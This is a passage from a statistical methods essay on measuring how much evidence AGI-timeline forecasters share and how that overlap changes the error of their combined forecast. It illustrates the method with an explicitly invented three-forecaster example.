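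To estimate shared evidence, the institute could ask each panelist for their own probability of rapid progress (f) and for their prediction of the average probability the rest of the panel will give in the same wave (g). It could then score g as soon as the wave closed.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have compared the weights people say they give to pieces of information with the weights inferred statistically from their judgements. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and found that people overstate how much they rely on minor information and understate how much they rely on one or two main pieces. In 1972, Slovic and two colleagues found that more experienced stockbrokers described their own weights less accurately. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty were more optimistic in 1989, because many of their subjects could pick out their own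 inferred weights from a list that included other people's.

Forecasters who overstate their minor sources seem more independent than they are. Suppose two forecasters each give a weight of 0.8 to the same chart and 0.2 to a private source, so their forecasts correlate at 0.94. If each instead reports 0.4 for the chart and 0.2 for each of three private sources, the analyst will calculate a correlation of 0.57.

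People may also prefer to say that their view is their own. One commenter suggested that Clarke's survey had attracted people with independent views because it's "cool" to have them. A second commenter thought they might have claimed an independent view when they had confusion, intuitions, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They added that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates strongly affected them even when they thought they had formed their own opinion.

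A reader of Clarke's original post argued that this can happen even to people who follow the technical reasons. Someone hears several reasons why AI is a certain number of years away and believes the reasons persuaded them, when they actually trusted the speaker, who also chose which reasons to mention. Clarke replied that accepting an argument you find convincing isn't deference.

His definition is sensible for deciding whom to credit, but it hides some of the overlap in evidence. A reader who checked Cotra's report line by line and a reader who just adopted her date both depend on her evidence. Yet the careful reader would answer "my own view" in Clarke's survey and be counted as independent. The high number of such answers is therefore weak evidence that respondents had separate information.

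What respondents have read can also change how they describe themselves. In a survey about the value AI adds to people's work, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR thinks they may have had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them. That survey wasn't about forecasting, but AGI forecasters who know the literature on deference might adjust their answers in a similar way.

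### Checking answers without an outcome

Organisers can't reward forecasters for reporting their weights honestly, because nobody will observe the true weights. They can more easily reward predictions of the panel's average, which is known when the survey closes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such intersubjective measures, which score people using other people's answers, among the ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. But predicting the average accurately wouldn't prove that someone had reported their sources truthfully.

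An experiment could measure how much people defer without asking them to judge it themselves. Another reader of Clarke's post suggested asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and asking again. For a claim that starts at even odds, two people with entirely separate evidence should combine their views by multiplying their odds, so a person at 40% who sees an expert at 70% should go to 61%. If they go only to 50%, they have moved 48% as far in log-odds as that rule implies, and that percentage is the weight they gave the expert's view. The method works only with claims on which participants haven't already heard the expert's view. Most people who forecast AGI have already heard Kokotajlo's, so the experiment would have to use less famous claims about AI and assume that people defer to the same extent on AGI.

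Checking a forecaster's points against their written explanation takes less work. Two readers who haven't seen the points could list the sources in the explanation and pick the one that seems to matter most. If a forecaster gives METR five points but discusses only its time-horizon graph, the analyst can ask about the mismatch or raise METR's weight. It is less informative when a source gets many points but no mention, because a short explanation may leave out something important.

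Agreement between a forecaster's rationale and the points they assign is the best available defence of self-reports, but the same person produces both. Someone who is wrong about why they expect AGI in 2033 will probably be wrong in both places. The timing of their revisions can expose the mistake. Lifland and colleagues named METR's November report as their biggest source, and they revised their forecast soon after it. If another forecaster gives METR no points but revises after each of its reports and not in months without one, the analyst should doubt the zero, unless the forecaster can name something else that came out at the same times.

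## Combining the four measures into one estimate

Measures of shared evidence can contradict each other. For example, a forecaster may give METR no weight in a questionnaire but still revise their forecast after each METR report. To combine the measures into a single overlap share, λ, for a pair of forecasters, an analyst has to know what each one can detect and whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate the overlap.

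| Proxy | Old evidence | Recent news | Shared method | Deference | Usual error in λ | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on resolved questions | Partly | After a delay | Partly | Partly | Too low if the questions miss a shared assumption about AGI, too high if one surprise decided many of them | Dozens of questions that both answered at about the same time |
| Cited sources | If cited | If cited | Seldom | Seldom | Too low, because people leave out conversations and background reading | Dated explanations from both |
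| Revisions | No | Yes | Partly | If one follows the other | Too low if forecasts appear on different days, too high if one event dominates | Several dated forecasts of one event from each |
| Self-reports | As remembered | Yes | If asked | Yes | Too low, because people overstate minor sources | A questionnaire that asks for weights |

Shared method is the hardest of these to detect. Two forecasters who put different data into the same kind of model may cite different sources and name different people, so the connection would appear only in their errors or revisions.

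### One pair of forecasters, step by step

Both forecasts must concern the same event and be made at about the same time. The analyst also needs to use the same baseline for all four measures, because λ measures only evidence beyond the baseline.

Before looking at any measurements, the analyst writes down a prior for the pair's overlap. For two people with separate noisy measurements of the outcome, λ equals δ, so a prior centred on 0.5 is a reasonable start when δ = 0.5. The prior should be higher for two people who share an office.

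Each reading must then be converted into an overlap share. For an error correlation, r, this uses the formula that links r to λ, with the δ the forecasters had on the resolved questions, which may be much higher than their δ for AGI. Climate scientists make a similar allowance for what no model can predict. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to treat climate models that share code, data and ideas. It describes two proposals that even independent simulations should have an error correlation of 0.5, because every model's error is calculated from the same observations.

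If two forecasters are about equally informed, the correlations from cited sources and self-reported weights approximately equal the share of evidence they have in common, λ. Revisions give only a range for λ. If a fraction f of each forecaster's evidence arrived while someone was recording their forecasts, and their revisions correlate at ρ, then λ lies between fρ and fρ + 1 − f, provided neither was revising on evidence the other already had. With f = 0.3 and ρ = 0.85, the range is 0.26 to 0.96.

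Weighting works better on the log-odds scale, ln(λ/(1 − λ)), because the result, converted back to an overlap, always stays between 0 and 1. An overlap of 0.5 becomes 0, and overlaps of 0.2 and 0.8 become −1.39 and 1.39. The analyst moves a reading up or down if its bias has a known direction, and gives it a standard deviation that covers both measurement noise and doubt about whether the measure applies to AGI. Each reading's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The central estimate is the weighted average of the prior and the readings, and its standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. The range within 1.645 standard deviations of the central estimate has a 90% chance of containing the true overlap, if the assumptions hold.

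This calculation treats the readings as independent, but they often aren't. A panelist who writes that METR's chart convinced them and then gives METR 60 points has made the same statement twice. The AI Futures Project's November post contains a revised forecast, a citation and a self-report, all pointing to METR's report on Anthropic. Counting them as three confirmations would repeat the mistake the analyst is trying to detect in the forecasts. A simple remedy is to average the readings that probably repeat each other, compute the variance of that average with the formula for correlated forecasts, and enter the result in the calculation as one reading.

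### Three invented forecasts

In this invented example, Farah, Gil and Hana forecast the same AGI event in the same week. Their dates are 2033, 2035 and 2040, which average 2036. The baseline date is 2045, with a typical error of 11.3 years, and each forecaster's typical error is 8 years, so δ is 0.5. The three also answered the same 40 AI questions, which have since resolved, and their δ on those was again 0.5. The analyst's prior for every pair is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. This gives a 90% range of 0.08 to 0.92, which is wide enough that the prior has little influence.

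Farah's and Gil's errors on the resolved questions correlate at 0.70, which gives λ = 0.70. Sampling noise from only 40 questions would justify a standard deviation of about 0.4 in log-odds. The analyst uses 1.25 because nobody knows how well the result carries over to AGI questions.

The forecasters' cited sources give an estimate of 0.70 for how much evidence they share, and their self-reports give 0.50. The analyst raises the citation estimate by 0.25 in log-odds to allow for sources the forecasters left out, and the self-report estimate by 0.6 because people overstate minor sources. The adjusted estimates are 0.75 and 0.65. The analyst gives each a standard deviation of 1.25 in log-odds and guesses that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The average of the two then has a weight (inverse variance) of 0.80, instead of the 1.28 it would have if the errors were independent.

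Their revisions give a range of 0.26 to 0.96. The midpoint is little more than a placeholder, so it gets a standard deviation of 2.

| Input for Farah and Gil | λ | Log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Resolved questions | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Cited sources and self-reports, averaged | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Revisions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The weighted average is 0.63 in log-odds, or λ = 0.65. The total weight is 2.13, which gives a standard deviation of 0.68 in log-odds and a 90% range of 0.38 to 0.85 for λ. With a prior of 0.7, the central value of λ would have been 0.69. The same steps give the results for the other pairs.

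| Pair | Resolved questions | Cited sources, adjusted | Self-reports, adjusted | Range from revisions | Low λ | Central λ | High λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah and Gil | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.26–0.96 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Farah and Hana | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.12–0.82 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Gil and Hana | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15–0.85 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Average | | | | | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

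The group's low and high values are the averages of the three pairs' low values and high values. This is deliberately cautious because the same doubts apply to every pair. If the estimate for one pair is too high, the others probably are too, and averaging would not cancel the error. Rounded, the group's overlap share is 0.3 at the low end, 0.6 in the middle and 0.8 at the high end.

At δ = 0.5, r equals λ. If each date has an error standard deviation of 8 years, the average of the three dates is typically off by 5.8 years at the low value of r, 6.9 at the central value and 7.4 at the high value. Assuming that the three were independent would give a typical error of 4.6 years.

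The average of three calibrated forecasters with δ = 0.5 can't have an error as low as 4.6 years, even if they try to avoid one another's sources. Together they explain a fraction 3δ/(1 + 2λ) of the outcome's variance. This fraction can't exceed 1, so λ must be at least 0.25, and the average must miss by at least 5.7 years. If an analyst's low value falls below such a limit, the analyst has made a mistake in λ or δ.

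If the forecasters are calibrated, the overlap also affects the best combined date. Their dates are 12, 10 and 5 years before the baseline, and dividing the total of 27 years by 1 + 2λ gives the combined shift. This gives combined dates of about 2028, 2033 and 2035 for the low, central and high overlap. The plain average is 2036 whatever the overlap. The 2028 date depends on the three having largely separate and sound reasons.

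### How informedness changes the result

The table keeps each forecaster's typical error at 8 years and changes only δ for AGI.

| δ | r at λ = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 | Typical error of the average, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83, 0.90, 0.95 | 7.5, 7.7, 7.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.62, 0.78, 0.89 | 6.9, 7.4, 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 5.8, 6.9, 7.4 |

At δ = 0.2, which is probably closer to the truth for AGI, moving from the low overlap to the high one adds only about four months to the typical error. The analyst could then report an error of nearly 8 years without resolving the disagreement about λ. The calibrated combination still depends on λ, ranging from 2028 to 2035 whatever δ is.

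Keeping the baseline fixed instead gives larger errors at a low δ. If the baseline still misses by 11.3 years and δ is 0.2, each forecaster misses by 10.1 years, and their average misses by 9.5 to 10.0. At δ = 0.7, λ would have to be at least 0.55, which rules out the low value of 0.3.

The λ inferred from resolved questions depends on the δ for those questions. Farah and Gil's error correlation of 0.70 gives λ = 0.55 if that δ was 0.4, and 0.80 if it was 0.6. An analyst who can't estimate this δ to within about 0.1 should use a wider standard deviation for the resulting λ.

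### Forecasts made at different times

The three invented forecasters answered in the same week, but real forecasts often come from different years. Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey answered in December 2024, before METR published its time-horizon chart, but the survey came out in September 2026. An analyst who went by the release date would wrongly assume that the respondents shared 2026's news with Metaculus or LEAP forecasters.

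Missing the news doesn't make the respondents a source of independent evidence, however. Suppose that a survey respondent had δ = 0.20 in December 2024, and that another forecaster knew exactly the same things then but had learned enough by November 2026 to reach δ = 0.30. The covariance of their forecasts is 0.20, so their correlation is 0.20/√(0.20 × 0.30) = 0.82. It is below 1 only because the other forecaster has learned more. The respondent knows nothing that the other forecaster doesn't, so the best combined forecast is the newer one alone, and averaging in the older one makes it worse.

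The old survey is valuable if its respondents had evidence of their own, as researchers in many specialised subfields may well have. To check, an analyst can build the table of sources using only evidence available by December 2024 and estimate the overlap for that date. Later evidence then counts as only the newer forecaster's. The survey has no revisions after 2024, so the analyst should leave out the revision correlation rather than enter it as zero, which would treat missing data as a sign of independence.

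### When the measures disagree

With the standard deviations in the example, readings of 0.15 and 0.85 for the same pair are only about two standard deviations apart, so a disagreement about one pair is often just noise. If the same kind of disagreement shows up in many pairs, it is worth finding the cause before averaging the readings.

When forecasters cite the same sources but their forecasts move separately, some of the forecasts may be stale. For example, two Metaculus users may both have relied on METR's chart, but only one may have returned to Metaculus since. Or one of them may have chosen a date for other reasons and mentioned the chart afterwards. To find out, the analyst can ask both for a new forecast. If the inactive forecaster's date changes sharply, the old one was stale and the citation was probably honest. If it stays the same despite important news from the cited source,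 the citation deserves less weight. But the forecaster may have decided that the news had no bearing on AGI, so the analyst should also ask for the reason.

Forecasters whose estimates move together without citing the same sources may be talking to each other, or one may be copying the other. The order of their revisions can help show this. If the analyst finds either, λ should rise towards the value given by the revision measure, at least for recent evidence.

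Two forecasters may overlap little on resolved questions but a lot in their reasoning about AGI. For example, Farah and Gil may disagree about next year's benchmark scores but both believe that a one-year time horizon would mean AGI. For an AGI forecast, the analyst should then give more weight to the overlap in reasoning, because the resolved questions never tested that shared belief.

Forecasters can also reason separately but make similar errors on resolved questions, and the questions themselves can be the cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that language models making rough numerical estimates err on the same items in the same direction. It lists shared knowledge, the way the items were constructed and errors in the answer key as possible causes. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing those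 items changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, so errors in the key weren't the main cause. Researchers could run the same check on a forecasting survey by dropping questions with outdated starting values or disputed outcomes and recalculating r.

### Checking the measures on resolved tournaments

The weights and adjustments in the example are guesses. An analyst could estimate them from tournaments whose questions have all resolved, by comparing the proxies with actual error correlations.

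The analyst would split a tournament's questions into two halves. They would use one half, without looking at the outcomes, to calculate how much each pair of forecasters overlaps in citations, revisions and self-reports, and the other half to calculate the correlation between the pair's errors. They would then regress that correlation on the three overlap measures to estimate how well each one predicts it, and could replace the guessed weights with the regression coefficients. Using separate halves prevents a single unusual question from producing both a shared citation and a shared error.

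Even a perfect proxy would score well below 1 in this test because the measured error correlations are noisy. Suppose the true error correlations vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.06, and measuring them on 40 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Real differences then account for about a quarter of the variance in the measured correlations, so a perfect proxy would correlate with them at only about 0.5. Since all the pairs face the same questions, the analyst also has to resample whole forecasters and whole questions to get valid error bars.

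Suitable data are patchy. Good Judgment Project forecasters could update whenever they liked, but seldom did. On a question about French banks, Satopää and colleagues count 1,669 predictions from 522 people over five months. That is about three each, too few for a good revision measure on a single question. Forecasting tournaments also provide written reasons. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), raters scored 5,190 of them and gave almost as much weight to length as to any pattern of reasoning, although length was a poor predictor of accuracy. Readers who estimate how much a forecaster relied on each source could also be swayed by length, so they need fixed coding rules.

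No published study appears to have tested whether human forecasters' citations, revisions or self-reports predict how strongly their errors correlate. The closest test, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), covered 6,608 Good Judgment Project forecasters and 497 resolved questions, and adjusted for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. Two teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters randomly assigned the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those assigned different training.

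This supports giving weight to evidence that people see each other's forecasts, but the effect is modest. If two people from different teams were both wrong on 6% of questions, two teammates would both be wrong on 6.9%, and an analyst would need thousands of pairs to detect the difference. Beaumaster and Schrater also warn that people may not have joined teams at random, so teammates may have been similar to begin with. The training result is also no reason to worry less about shared models of AI progress, since a general course in forecasting doesn't teach people which trend to extend.

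*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested provenance more directly, using language models. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Across three datasets, the recorded model characteristics, including accuracy, explained 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement, so knowing the models' origins still left much unexplained. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A test on human forecasters would therefore have to control for accuracy, or it might attribute to shared citations an effect that comes from skill.

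*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear extra correlation between models of the same family. It covered only about 15 models and a different task, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size that Kim and colleagues measured.

Climate research offers the best precedent for judging dependence in advance. Boé (2018), in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections*, counted the whole components, such as the ocean or the atmosphere, that pairs of climate models shared. Pairs that shared more components had more similar results, including their projections of future change, and even a single shared component generally had a visible effect. This tests whether shared components predict similar outputs, rather than similar errors, because nobody can yet measure the errors in projections for later this century.

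Batchelor and Dua (1995), in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, recorded the theories and techniques used by a panel of US economists. They then measured how the chance that combining forecasts reduces the error variance depends on the panel's diversity in these respects. A panel of AGI forecasters could adopt this design and record each forecaster's data sources as well as their methods.

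A controlled experiment could set how much evidence forecasters share. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a language model some shared documents and some that only one copy saw, on 375 questions from a prediction market. Their formula predicts an error correlation of 0.5 when half the weight is on shared documents and both kinds of evidence contribute equally variable errors. Researchers could vary the share of common evidence, estimate it from the models' written reasons, and compare the estimates with the true share.

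The same experiment could also settle a disagreement between two theories. Li and colleagues assume that errors come from the evidence a forecaster has seen, so forecasters with no documents in common would have uncorrelated errors. In the partial information framework, errors come from what a forecaster has not seen, so the same forecasters' errors could still be highly correlated. Training is another common source of error for language models. The three models that Spiro tested received only each question's title and background, and their errors still correlated at 0.77.

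Success on resolved tournaments wouldn't guarantee success on AGI. In one study that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, choosing climate models for how well they reproduced average temperatures from 1956 to 2013 also worked well in tests for the rest of the century. Choosing them for their historical temperature trends improved the fit to the past but not to the future. Likewise, an overlap measured on AI questions over one year may not hold for a question that takes ten years to resolve.

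The same researchers test such methods by treating one climate model as if it were the real world. An analyst could do this with AGI forecasts before anything resolves. They would take one LEAP panelist's most recent date as the outcome, combine the dates other panelists gave earlier, and check whether allowing for overlap brings the result closer to that outcome than a plain average does. They would repeat this for every panelist, after removing close collaborators, whose forecasts would predict one another too easily. The test could expose weights that don't work, but it would miss an error shared by the whole panel, because the stand-in outcome would contain it too.
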